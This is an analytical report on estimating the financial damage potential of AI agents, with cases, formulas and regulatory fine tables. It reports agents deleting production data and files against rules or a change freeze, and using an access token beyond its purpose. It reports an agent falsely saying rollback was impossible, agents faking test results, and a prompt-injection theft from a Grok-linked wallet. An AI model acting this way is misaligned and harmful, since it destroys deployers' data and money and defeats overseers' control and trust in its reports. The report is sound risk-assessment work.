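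### A bad bargain the agent was allowed to make

Shops sometimes sell at a loss and traders sometimes buy shares that fall, even when nothing has malfunctioned. So when an agent makes a bad deal that it had the authority to make, it isn't obvious whether the agent caused the loss or the deployer took an ordinary business risk.

The best-documented examples come from Project Vend, in which the AI company Anthropic and the safety-testing firm Andon Labs had a Claude model, nicknamed Claudius, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack. Anthropic reported that customers talked it into giving them discount codes and free items, including a tungsten cube. A chart reproduced by The Decoder shows the shop's net worth from 13 March to 17 April 2025. The steepest fall came when Claudius bought a lot of metal cubes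 and then offered them for less than it had paid.

Claudius was authorised to do all of this, but authorisation doesn't settle whether the losses count as the agent's. The refund agent that paid out on delivered parcels also had permission to issue each refund, and those payments were plainly a failure. Judging by results alone would be too broad, because it would count every unsold product as an agent failure.

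A better test compares the agent's outcome with what a competent employee would have achieved with the same instructions and information at the time. The difference is the agent's loss. Claudius quoted prices for metal cubes without doing any research, which a competent shopkeeper would have done, so it caused the shortfall on the cubes. If it had priced them sensibly and the office had then lost interest, the unsold stock would have been business risk. Claudius also passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that sells online for $15. A competent shopkeeper would have accepted, but no money left the shop, so the missed $85 is forgone profit and not a direct loss.

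The test is harder to apply to a contract that Claudius nearly made later. In the second phase, which Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes, an employee proposed fixing the price of onions for January. Claudius and a second agent acting as its manager were ready to agree on 400 pounds at $0.65, with the two sides settling the difference from the market price. If p is the price per pound in January, the shop would have paid

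400 × (p − 0.65)

dollars, or received money if the result was negative. At $2 a pound it would have owed $540. The manager agent called $260 the "baseline", but that was the most the shop could have gained, if onions became free. Its possible loss had no upper limit. Another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts, and the agents dropped the plan. A competent shopkeeper might not know that law either, but would probably have asked somebody before betting on onion prices.

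The setup kept the losses small. Claudius had only a small shop's stock to give away, and in the second phase it had no access to a payment interface, so a human checked every purchase. When journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* tested the shop, they got it to give away nearly all its stock, including a PlayStation 5 that they had talked it into buying. The newspaper's headline figure for the loss, quoted in NextDraft's *Bottom of the News*, was "hundreds of dollars". The same weakness in an agent with a large wholesale account could cost far more.

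The second phase also showed that limiting one kind of giveaway can increase losses from another. The manager agent cut discounts by about 80% and halved the number of free items, but it tripled refunds and doubled store credits. A full refund costs a shop as much revenue as four 25% discounts on the same item, so a cap needs to cover discounts, refunds and credits together. Weeks with a negative margin still largely disappeared, which Anthropic credits mostly to better tools and to making Claudius check prices and delivery times before quoting them.

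A later Andon Labs experiment shows how hard it is to separate an agent's failures from business risk in the accounts. The company's agent Luna has run a shop in San Francisco since April 2026. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports that after five months a little over $60,000 was left of the $100,000 budget, on revenue of about $20,000. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), Andon Labs had signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. Five months' rent comes to $37,500. The reports don't show which bills came out of the budget, but the rent, which the agent didn't choose, could alone explain nearly all of the fall.

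Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, cites an Associated Press report that Mona, an AI agent running a café in Stockholm, had spent over $16,000 of its $21,000 within about a month, with $5,700 in sales. Andon Labs hoped that much of this was setup cost. But Mona had also made purchasing mistakes, ordering 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. An Andon Labs employee suggested that Mona lost track of old orders once they fell outside the text it could process at one time.

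Whether a loss counts as an agent failure or a business risk matters less for estimating potential damage than for deciding whether to keep the agent. A failing agent can enter any deal its permissions allow, so the worst case is the largest commitment it can make, however the loss is classified.

### Destroyed data and systems

When an agent deletes data, the loss is the cost of recreating whatever can't be restored from a usable copy. The number of deleted files is a poor guide to that cost. In September 2026, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, a developer posted on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The developer had asked it to repair copies of some software and leave the originals alone. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* explains that the test copy contained 614 links that looked like ordinary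 folders but pointed to the live files. While clearing out the test copy, the agent followed the links and deleted the originals.

The deletion also wiped out the earlier versions stored on the same computer by Git, the version-control program. Claude Code has an undo feature, but as Türkiye Gazetesi's *Yapay zeka ajanı 48 bin dosyayı sildi* points out, it doesn't cover files that the agent deletes with shell commands. Everything known about the case comes from the developer's post, which has since been deleted, and the reports give no monetary figure for the loss. Nobody could realistically have stepped in within 103 seconds, so only a copy outside the agent's reach could have limited the loss. With a nightly copy on another machine, the developer would have lost at most a day's work.

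In a better-confirmed case from July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted the production database of Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr. Lemkin was building an application with the agent and had forbidden changes at the time. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed the deletion, called it "unacceptable" and, according to SFist (2025), offered Lemkin a refund. Neither man published a figure for the loss.

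The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a system to an earlier state, was impossible. In posts that LatestLY quotes, Lemkin wrote that "the rollback did work", although Fortune (2025) describes the recovery as manual. The Stack found that Replit's documentation already described a rollback covering database changes. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have abandoned data that he could still restore. Deployers therefore need a recovery procedure that doesn't rely on the agent's account of the damage. Replit afterwards separated development databases from production ones, which makes a deletion like this much harder. ITPro reported that after an agent deleted the database of PocketOS, a car-rental software company, in 2026, the company hosting the data also added safeguards for agents.

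Another reported deletion may not have been caused by an agent. In October 2026 the Swedish channel TV4 postponed a season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige* from 22 November to 2027 because the finished edit had vanished. Unnamed sources told the newspaper *Aftonbladet* that the production company, Mastiff, had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had erased the season. According to The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*, TV4 first said it knew nothing about an AI agent, then denied that one had acted on its own, and finally blamed "the human factor" at Mastiff rather than AI. Both accounts would fit if a person had given an agent too much access, but TV4 hasn't published its investigation.

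The lost edit, the failed backup, the postponement and the survival of the raw footage are all confirmed. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show* quotes *Aftonbladet*'s estimate of "several hundred days of work". No one has put a price on that work. If the estimate means 300 working days at $500 each, recutting the season would cost $150,000, or less if the editors remember their earlier choices. The surviving footage limits the loss, because refilming the season would presumably cost far more than recutting it.

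### Runaway computing bills

Running an agent costs money, often for each call to a model or another online service. An agent stuck in a loop can therefore lose money without doing anything else wrong. The formula for repeated errors gives the size of the bill if the price of a call is used as the loss per faulty action. Halamish and Tokarev describe a coding agent that kept retrying and spent $4,200 in three hours, or $1,400 an hour. At that rate, the loop would have cost $88,200 over the 63 hours from Friday evening to Monday morning.

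The public reports that Cyera collected list three separate loops that each cost $47,000. One made 2.3 million calls over a weekend, or about two cents a call. Because the three amounts are identical, the reports could be describing versions of one story. No invoices support the amounts.

A prepaid balance or a spending cap that the provider enforces limits the loss to a known amount. An email alert limits the loss only if somebody reads it and stops the agent. With a flat subscription, the provider may bear the cost of heavy use, so the deployer's loss depends on the contract as well as on how much the agent uses.

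High AI bills don't always mean a fault. Luna's AI costs were about $20,000 in five months, as much as its shop took in. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café's AI bill matches or exceeds its sales on many days. These are normal running costs of an unprofitable business, whereas a runaway cost is spending beyond what the job needs.

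### Theft through a manipulated agent

A thief who manipulates an agent can take as much as the agent can send, and may be able to raise that limit first. In May 2026 an attacker stole about 3 billion tokens of the cryptocurrency DRB from a wallet linked to Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Bankr, a service whose agent carries out crypto transactions on instructions posted to the social network X, had created the wallet automatically for Grok's X account. Bankr's team says the company holds no keys to the wallet and that whoever controls the X account controls it. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* describes how the attacker gave the wallet a membership token, which unlocked Bankr's full transfer tools. A coded message, in Morse according to the OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), then got Grok to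 issue a transfer instruction, which Bankr's agent carried out.

An estimate of the possible damage based on the wallet's permissions before the attack would have been too low, because a stranger could expand those permissions with a gift. An earlier version of Bankr's agent ignored replies from Grok to prevent this kind of attack, but the developers dropped the block when they rewrote the software. A deployer whose estimate relied on the block would have needed to revise that estimate after the rewrite.

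Estimates of the tokens' value range from $150,000 to $200,000. Bankr's founder said 80% of the funds had been returned. AMBCrypto puts the share at 80% to 88%, returned in other cryptocurrencies, and cautions that official statements haven't fully verified this. If the tokens were worth $174,000 and 80% came back, the net loss was about $35,000. A group representing DRB holders disputes Bankr's account and says the attacker offered to return the money only after people had identified him.

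Luck played a large part in this recovery. According to CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*, once a wallet has signed and broadcast a transfer, getting the money back depends on the other party, public pressure or the police. An estimate of potential damage should therefore assume that none of the money will be recovered. It is also unclear who bore the direct loss, since Bankr's founder said that nobody at xAI administered the wallet.

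Payment agents may be harder to manipulate than agents that handle email. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) found lower attack success rates in simulated finance settings, although attacks still succeeded more than 25% of the time overall against the most robust agent they tested. A list of approved recipients that the agent can't edit would have stopped the Bankr transfer even if the manipulation worked.

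### The repair bill after recovery

The time spent recovering deleted data is a direct loss, even if nobody bills for it. In August 2026 a Claude model deleted the 700 GB home directory of the developer Sebastien Guillemot while testing a script meant to prevent such accidents. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that he pieced most of it back together from version-control records, session logs and other sources.

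A company has to pay staff to find out what the agent changed, restore it and check the result. Five engineers working for three days at $800 a day each cost $12,000, even if no records are lost. This cost depends on how many records the agent could have changed, because the engineers have to check them to know which ones it left alone. Complete logs that the agent can't alter make the search much shorter.

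Damage takes longest to find when it is hard to see. Halamish and Tokarev count 23 incidents of what they call silent integrity failure, such as made-up records that pass for real ones or faked test results that hide broken code. If an agent has been inventing a few entries a day for three months, last night's backup contains false entries too. The deployer has to restore the last clean copy and redo three months of legitimate changes, or check every entry made since then.

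### Why few amounts become public

Direct loss is the easiest of the four kinds to measure. Payment records show the date, amount and recipient, and invoices show computing costs. An accountant doesn't have to estimate how customers would have behaved without the incident. The main difficulties are valuing unusual assets and staff time.

Companies publish very few loss figures. According to a second-hand report on the news site Claw Times, 65% of organisations surveyed by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, had at least one security incident caused by AI agents in the past year, and 35% of cases led to financial losses. If that means 35% of the affected organisations, about 23% of all those surveyed lost money. Yet Cyera's search of 7,246 public records found only 19 incidents of financial harm.

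Halamish and Tokarev suggest that some companies don't disclose agent incidents because they contain the damage quickly and see no need to, some because they want to protect their reputation, and others because they never notice. Their company sells data security, so it benefits if the hidden total is large, but the reasons are plausible. Most companies also don't have to publish a loss that is small relative to their accounts.

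The amounts that do come out tend to come from people who can't hide a loss or don't want to:

| Case | Published loss | Who confirms it | What came back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobstar Wilde | $441,000 at market price, about $40,000 on resale | Public ledger for the transfer; the value is disputed | No reported return |
| Grok's wallet | $150,000 to $200,000 | Public ledger for the transfer; Bankr for the recovery | About 80%, by Bankr's account |
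| Replit | No sum | The victim and Replit's chief executive, for the deletion | The data |
| *The Challenge Sverige* | Several hundred days of work | TV4 for the lost edit; unnamed sources for the agent's role and the days | Nothing, but the raw footage survived |
| 48,218 files | No sum | Only the victim | No reported recovery |
| Project Vend, newspaper test | Hundreds of dollars | The newspaper that ran the test | No reported recovery |

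Cryptocurrency thefts probably appear so often among the published cases because anyone can read the ledger, and Project Vend probably appears because its operators set out to publish what went wrong. A manufacturer whose agent paid the wrong supplier would have no public ledger exposing the loss and no similar reason to publish the amount. The published cases show how agents lose money, but the largest of them is therefore a poor guide to the largest loss a company could suffer.

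## Indirect loss: effects on customers and markets

Most indirect losses consist of sales that never took place, customers who didn't renew and partners who moved their orders elsewhere.

Sales lost during an interruption are the simplest part:

lost margin = hours down × sales per hour × share of buyers who don't come back × margin

Suppose the retailer that closed its site for a day normally sells $10,000 of goods an hour. If 40% of the shoppers return later in the week to buy, it loses $144,000 of sales. It still has the unsold goods, so at a 25% margin it loses $36,000 of profit. The margin is much higher for businesses that sell time, such as hotels. When a room stays empty on Saturday, the hotel loses that night's revenue and saves little more than the cost of cleaning.

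Customers who leave for good can cost more than the interruption. In the example of the booking company whose table an agent deleted, 300 customers left because of the outage. If each would have brought in a margin of $200 a year for another three years, their departure costs the company $180,000.

Partners that rely on the deployer's systems may lose far more than the deployer does. For example, a parts supplier's agent might cancel a delivery by mistake, stopping a car factory for a shift and costing it $2 million. If the contract sets a $50,000 penalty for late delivery, the supplier pays that as a regulatory loss, and the factory bears the remaining $1.95 million. The supplier's indirect loss is the profit on any future orders that the factory gives to another supplier.

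### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS, a small company, makes software that car-rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, published on 25 April 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, described what had happened the previous afternoon. The coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's test environment when its login details didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's data.

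The agent searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know that it could also delete volumes. The volume held both the live database and the backups that PocketOS relied on, and a single command deleted them in nine seconds. The agent's written rules forbade unrequested destructive commands, but the agent ran one anyway.

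On Saturday morning people arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane had put a three-month-old backup into service, so the software ran, but every booking and account created in those three months was missing. He spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. The payment company Stripe was also still billing the newest customers for accounts that no longer existed in the database.

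More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data. The 30-hour figure refers to that wait, although it often appears as the length of the outage. By the 30-hour mark, Crane's customers were already working with the old copy. Their service was badly degraded for a long period, but Crane doesn't say how long the software was completely down.

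Accounts of the recovery differ, mainly because some were written before it. Jacobs (2026), in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, treated the three months of records as permanently lost, but on the Sunday Crane announced that Railway had recovered them. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that both sides later confirmed this to ABC News and said the restoration took 30 minutes once Railway's chief executive got in touch. Railway keeps separate off-site copies in case of disasters. Its engineer Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that the deletion made the backups look unavailable in the interface.

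Abdelwahab writes that the customer has "all their data" again. PC Gamer's *Here we go again* calls the recovered material a more recent backup, which would be missing some data if Railway made it some time before the deletion. Neither PocketOS nor Railway has published a count of missing records. PocketOS most likely got back everything, or everything up to shortly before the deletion, about two days after losing it. Railway has since added a 48-hour delay, with an undo option, to deletions made through its API.

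The recovery reduced the permanent loss of data to little or nothing, but it couldn't give the rental firms their Saturday back. Those costs fell on several parties, and only some of them enter PocketOS's own figure:

| Who bore the cost | What it consisted of | When it enters PocketOS's damage potential |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Two days of recovery work by the founder, billing records to correct, legal advice | Always, as direct loss |
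| Rental firms | Emergency manual work, missing bookings, any rentals they lost | If they receive refunds, bring successful claims or cancel |
| People renting cars | Possible delays at the counter | If their complaints reach PocketOS through a claim or a lost customer |
| Railway | Staff time for the recovery and for changing its software | If it charges PocketOS or ends the contract |

Nobody has published a sum for any of these. In a hypothetical case, a software firm has 200 customers, and each loses $800 in staff time and missed rentals over such a weekend, for a total of $160,000. If the firm refunds each customer a monthly fee of $200, $40,000 of that loss moves to the firm as direct loss, and the customers bear the other $120,000.

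### Whether to count harm to other people

Economists call a cost that falls on somebody outside the decision an externality. Damage potential includes such a cost, even an injury or a death, only if it leads to a claim, a penalty or lost business for the organization that deployed the agent. If a pharmacy's agent changes the dose on a prescription and the patient dies, the pharmacy's figure includes only the money it loses through lawsuits, regulatory penalties and departing customers. That loss is zero if nobody traces the death to the agent.

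The main reason to count such harm anyway is that ignoring it leads deployers to spend too little on prevention. Suppose the software firm has a one-in-five chance each year of the bad weekend, and a separate backup that would prevent it costs $20,000 a year. Apart from the firm's own repair work, the backup saves the firm an expected $8,000 a year in refunds, so it looks wasteful. If customers' losses are included, the expected saving is $32,000. Nagaraj and Lee reach the same conclusion with a model of many firms whose systems can infect one another. In the model, each firm invests too little in prevention, and the shortfall grows in proportion to how far its failure can spread.

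Insolvency makes the problem worse. A company can't pay out more than its assets and insurance cover, so a small firm has a lower damage potential than a large one running the same dangerous agent. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI agents, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) point out that the state ends up as insurer of last resort for the remainder, which weakens everyone's incentive to be careful. They also warn that a single appeal ruling or new law could expand liability for many companies at once. Losses that customers bear this year may therefore fall on the deployer next year.

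Trout and colleagues cite US nuclear power as a model for making an industry pay for some of this harm. Private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of an accident, the plant operators together cover about $13 billion more, and the government backs the rest. An operator's worst-case loss therefore includes a share of the cost of other operators' accidents. A similar scheme for AI companies would raise their damage potential even if the capabilities of their own systems did not change.

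There are also good reasons to keep the figure narrow. A finance department uses it to decide how much capital or insurance the company needs to survive, and losses that customers bear don't threaten its survival. Several firms may also count the same harm. If Cursor, Anthropic, Railway and PocketOS each included the same $160,000 of customer losses, their figures would add up to $640,000. Some of a deployer's losses aren't losses to society, because a competitor gains the sale when shoppers switch. The deployer also can't see its customers' accounts, and would have to put a price on an injury or a life.

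Most of these objections are to adding the two amounts, so a deployer can meet them by keeping the amounts separate. Alongside its own damage potential, it can record the largest plausible harm to others in suitable units, such as dollars, working hours or people injured. Nagaraj and Lee's framework treats harm as several separate quantities and allows hard limits that no saving elsewhere can offset. They describe the aim as keeping "not for sale" distinct from "very expensive". Under such a limit, the pharmacy would have to stop the agent from changing doses by itself, even if its lawyers expected it to pay very little.

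### Failures that many firms share

PocketOS's customers were all harmed at once because they used the same software. The same thing happened on a much larger scale on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million Windows machines had crashed by then, and staff had to repair many of them by hand.

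The cloud-outage insurer Parametrix estimated the direct loss at $5.4 billion for the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft. It expected insurance to cover 10% to 20% of that, or roughly $0.5 billion to $1.1 billion. The worldwide total must be higher, since the estimate leaves out smaller firms and most other countries.

Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights in five days and lost around $500 million. Delta counted $380 million in lost revenue and $170 million in extra costs, minus $50 million saved on fuel. Other airlines recovered sooner, so how much a firm loses when a failure hits many firms at once depends heavily on how quickly it can restart. Delta sued CrowdStrike, whose lawyers had argued that the contract capped its liability in the single-digit millions of dollars. If that argument succeeds, CrowdStrike will repay less than 2% of Delta's loss.

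No AI agent was involved in the outage, and a faulty model update would differ from it in two ways. A crashed computer is obvious at once, whereas an agent whose judgement has become slightly worse keeps working, and its errors accumulate until somebody notices. But the provider can restore the old model for everybody centrally, without sending a technician to each machine, although this would not undo the actions the agents took in the meantime.

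Such an update could reach a large part of the market. According to Trout and colleagues, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for over 80% of deployments. The figure comes from Menlo Ventures, a venture-capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, and elsewhere in the report it appears as a share of the market, which is a different measure. The concentration is still plausible. In a small precedent for the risk, OpenAI made its model GPT-4o more agreeable in 2025 and reversed the change a week later, after many users found the model sycophantic.

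Trout and colleagues think the risk is reduced because each provider runs several families of models, which tend to fail in different ways, and because most application developers keep a second provider ready. A second provider helps when the first one goes offline, because software can easily detect that no answer has arrived. It doesn't help much when the first keeps answering but gives wrong answers. Some weaknesses could also affect every provider at once, such as hidden instructions that copy themselves from agent to agent. So far researchers have only demonstrated these, and none has caused a major loss.

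Shared models also matter inside a single company. A company with many agents may assume that their failures will be spread out over time, so that a bad day for one is a normal day for the rest. Nagaraj and Lee test this by giving each simulated session a score that combines a random factor F, shared by all agents, with a random factor εᵢ of its own. Session i comes under attack when

√r · F + √(1 − r) · εᵢ < Φ⁻¹(0.03)

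Here r sets how much the agents have in common, and the right-hand side is the level below which a standard normal variable falls 3% of the time. With r set to 0.55, about 0.25% of sessions are attacked when F has its median value, and about 41% are attacked when F takes a value so bad that it occurs only once in a hundred draws. An attacker would usually hit around eight of 256 independent agents. With the shared factor, the attacker would hit one or none in a typical draw and more than a hundred in a very bad one.

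They then calculate how much money a deployer would have to set aside per agent to cover recoverable losses in all but the worst 1% of cases:

| Agents | Amount per agent | Total |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | $2,245 | $2,245 |
| 256 agents that fail independently | $153 | about $39,000 |
| 256 agents that share a model | $782 | about $200,000 |

In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, pooling 256 agents cuts the amount per agent by 93% if they are independent and by 65% if they share a model. With a shared model, the amount stops falling near $782, so adding more agents no longer dilutes the risk. These amounts depend on the simulation's illustrative inputs. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that agents on one model earn "zero diversification credit", but that holds only in the limiting case where all the agents' losses rise and fall together.

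An analyst who examines one use case at a time can miss the risk of many sessions going wrong together. When Nagaraj and Lee raised r from 0.55 to 0.80, the results for single sessions stayed within every limit they had set, because the change affects only how many sessions go wrong together. A popular model is also a better target. An attack on it may cost the same to develop whether ten companies use the model or ten thousand, while the attacker's possible takings grow with the number of users.

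When a failure hits several deployers at once, fewer of each deployer's customers leave, because they can't easily move to a competitor that is also down. But the outage may last longer and add to the indirect loss, because everybody is asking the same few suppliers for help.

### Trading agents and market prices

A trading agent can harm people who have no dealings with its deployer, because its orders move the price for everyone who holds the same asset. The survey *Agentic Trading* (2026) explains that agents with similar training data and reasoning may settle on the same strategy and reach their automatic selling points at the same moment, causing a rush to sell that makes the price more volatile.

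Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, measured how large the effect could be. They first showed each of three language models 108 market situations, three times each, and asked for one order on a holding of 300 shares. Half of the situations included an unsourced report that the US securities regulator was investigating the company. With the report, one model sold in 77% of cases and the other two sold every time, nearly always the entire holding.

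Wang and Saxena then simulated a market for a share worth $100, in which each agent made a decision every four minutes and made the same choices at the same rates as before. Without agents, the false report lowered the price by 0.1%. With 100 agents based on the DeepSeek model, the price fell by at least 5% in 2% of the runs. With 150 agents this happened in 30% of runs, with 200 in 92%, and with 300 or more in every run. The other two models gave similar results. Two hundred agents with 300 shares each hold only $6 million of the stock.

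Agents could also deepen a fall that someone else started. In one test, a large seller pushed the price down by 9.2%, about as far as in the US "flash crash" of 2010, when prices collapsed and recovered within the hour. With 400 agents that sell when prices drop, the fall was 17.3%. The trading pause that US exchanges use for large stocks didn't start in any of 300 runs with the false report. An automatic freeze on orders and strict loss limits, both enforced outside the model, removed both effects.

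The number of agents needed for a crash applies only to a thinly traded stock. In the simulation, selling $12 million of shares over ten minutes lowers the price by 2.6%, and the shares of a very large company would move much less. Real agents also differ from one another more than simulated copies do. Still, by September 2026 the American broker Robinhood had reported more than 150,000 accounts traded by agents, so a few hundred of them could plausibly hold the same small stock.

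Agreement among agents can also keep prices accurate. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) describes a simulated market in which agents gradually replace traders who buy and sell at random. With all three families of models, the price stayed closer to the asset's underlying value as the number of agents grew. These agents had accurate information about the value. Wang and Saxena's agents were reacting to a false report, and their tendency to act alike caused the crash.

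An agent's effect on a market also depends on the model it runs. In the experiments of *Machine Spirits* (2026), some models drove the price of an asset up to 14.9 times its underlying value, while markets made up entirely of one frontier model stayed close to what economic theory predicts for rational traders. Markets with five agents running the small model Qwen3-14B and one agent of another kind produced a bubble in every run. In *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), Llama 3.1 70B created severe bubbles, while its successor, Llama 3.3 70B, priced the asset almost exactly right. Replacing the model behind a trading agent can therefore change the agent's effect on the market even if its permissions and limits stay the same, so the deployer needs to test the agent again.

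The deployer's loss figure includes only part of the harm from a crash. The deployer loses money directly if its agent sells at the bottom. If it trades for customers, they may claim compensation or leave, and a regulator may act. Other investors who sell in the panic bear their own losses, and whoever buys from them at low prices makes a matching gain. Investors who hold on through a short crash lose nothing permanently.

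### An estimate of several trillion dollars

The largest published figure for a shared failure is Trout and colleagues' worst case, in which an AI disaster does about $100 billion of direct damage and reduces US output by several trillion dollars over five years. The direct damage would be more than 18 times Parametrix's estimate for the CrowdStrike outage. Most of the loss would come from the reaction, as insurers excluded AI from their policies, companies stopped adopting it or switched it off, regulators restricted it, and investors pulled out.

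The measure behind this is the total shortfall in output over five years compared with a forecast. The US economy produces about $30 trillion a year, so a $3 trillion shortfall would be around 2% of five years' output, a serious but conceivable slowdown.

Even so, the support for the estimate is weak. Trout and colleagues reason by analogy with two University of Cambridge cyberattack scenarios rather than modeling an AI failure. The first, from 2014, is about a "logic bomb" in software, and the second, from 2015, is about the US power grid. They are also inconsistent about the region, referring to trillions of US output in their summary but to North America and Europe together in the detailed discussion.

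The paper's main historical example points to a total much smaller than $3 trillion. It puts the total cost of the attacks of 11 September 2001 at about $150 billion in today's money, of which $56 billion was the direct loss of life and property. At that ratio of 2.7 to 1, $100 billion of direct damage would lead to a total of about $270 billion. Reaching $3 trillion would take a ratio of 30 to 1.

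Trout and colleagues could reply that the government limited the damage after 2001 by stepping in when terrorism insurance collapsed, and that the economy now depends heavily on AI investment of about $400 billion a year. Both points make a higher ratio possible, but neither shows how high it would be. If the forecast already includes future gains from AI, part of the shortfall would also be growth that never happened. The lead author works for a company that specialises in insuring AI and so has an interest in the subject, and the report notes that its many contributors don't necessarily endorse every claim.

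A deployer can't include a share of these trillions in the figure for one agent, but it can check whether its loans or customer contracts require insurance for its AI systems. If they do, a disaster at another firm could make that insurance unavailable and force the deployer to switch off a working agent. Trout and colleagues write that after the 2001 attacks, airlines stopped flying and builders halted major projects because their loan agreements required insurance that they could no longer buy.

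## Regulatory penalties and legal liability

When an agent harms people outside the company, the law is the main way the deployer comes to bear the cost. In the example of the software firm whose customers lost $160,000 over a weekend, the firm refunded $40,000. A court could order it to pay some or all of the rest.

Estimates of regulatory loss often start with the largest fine the statute allows, because it is easy to look up. Regulators rarely impose that much, but they can also suspend a permit, order repairs or ban a product, and the law doesn't cap what such an order costs the company. A deployer that counts only the statutory maximum can therefore overestimate the fine but underestimate the total loss.

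### The largest fines the law allows

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) matters for almost any agent that handles customer records. Article 83 allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking the basic principles of data protection or violating people's rights over their data. The maximum is €10 million or 2% for failing in more specific duties, such as reporting a data breach on time.

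The EU AI Act has fines of the same form. Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* reproduces the text as amended in July 2026. The highest fine is for uses the Act prohibits, such as manipulating people into harmful decisions. Deployers can also be fined for neglecting their duties when using a high-risk system, breaking transparency rules (for example, by passing off a deepfake as real) or giving an authority wrong information. Under a separate article, the European Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models if it finds that they acted intentionally or negligently.

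Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the duties for high-risk systems will not apply until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system already in service on those dates stays exempt until its design changes significantly, though public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A deployer that replaces the model behind an agent may lose the exemption if regulators count that as a significant change. Many agents, probably including the shop's refund agent, will never be classed as high-risk.

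Fines for financial firms can be a higher percentage of turnover. MiFID II, the EU directive on investment firms, requires firms that trade by algorithm to have controls that stop faulty orders. Member states must allow maximum fines of at least €5 million or up to 10% of annual turnover for breaking the directive.

New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 apply to the companies that train the most powerful models. The New York law does not cover a company that only uses, licenses or builds on somebody else's model, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. California's penalty clause (California Legislature, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*) covers only large developers, and only the state's attorney general can enforce it.

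For a firm with a worldwide turnover of €2 billion, the maximums are:

| Rule | Maximum fine | At €2 billion turnover | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, principles and people's rights | €20 million or 4% | €80 million | Yes |
| GDPR, specific duties such as breach reports | €10 million or 2% | €40 million | Yes |
| AI Act, prohibited uses | €35 million or 7% | €140 million | Yes |
| AI Act, transparency | €15 million or 3% | €60 million | Yes |
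| AI Act, deployers of high-risk systems | €15 million or 3% | €60 million | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, wrong information to an authority | €7.5 million or 1% | €20 million | Yes |
| AI Act, providers of general-purpose models | €15 million or 3% | None for a deployer | Yes |
| MiFID II | At least €5 million or up to 10% | €200 million, for an investment firm | Yes |
| RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | None for a deployer | January 2027 |
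| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | None for a deployer | Yes |

If one set of linked data operations breaks several GDPR rules, the total fine can't exceed the maximum for the most serious violation. Authorities enforcing the AI Act must take account of fines that other authorities have already imposed for the same conduct.

Under the AI Act, the maximum fine for a small or medium-sized company is the lower of the fixed amount and the percentage of turnover. A company with a turnover of €20 million can therefore be fined at most €600,000 for neglecting a deployer's duties. The GDPR has no such rule, so the same company could in theory be fined €20 million, its entire annual turnover. The 2026 amendment to the AI Act extended the lower limit to somewhat larger companies, but not for prohibited uses. One of these companies with a turnover of €100 million could therefore be fined up to €3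 million for most violations and up to €35 million for a prohibited use.

The maximum penalties under New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 are very small for the companies they apply to. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, New York's legislators first set the maximums at $10 million and, for repeat violations, $30 million, then cut both by 90%. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists a similar cut in SB 53, from $10 million to $1 million. A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in less than an hour.

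### What regulators have imposed

Fines in AI cases have been much smaller than the European maximums. In 2025 Italy's data-protection authority fined Luka, the company behind the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million, partly for processing users' data without a valid legal basis. The GDPR maximum for a company of Luka's size is €20 million. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) collected $1 million from accessiBe, which had overstated what its AI tool could do for website accessibility, and $193,000 from DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer".

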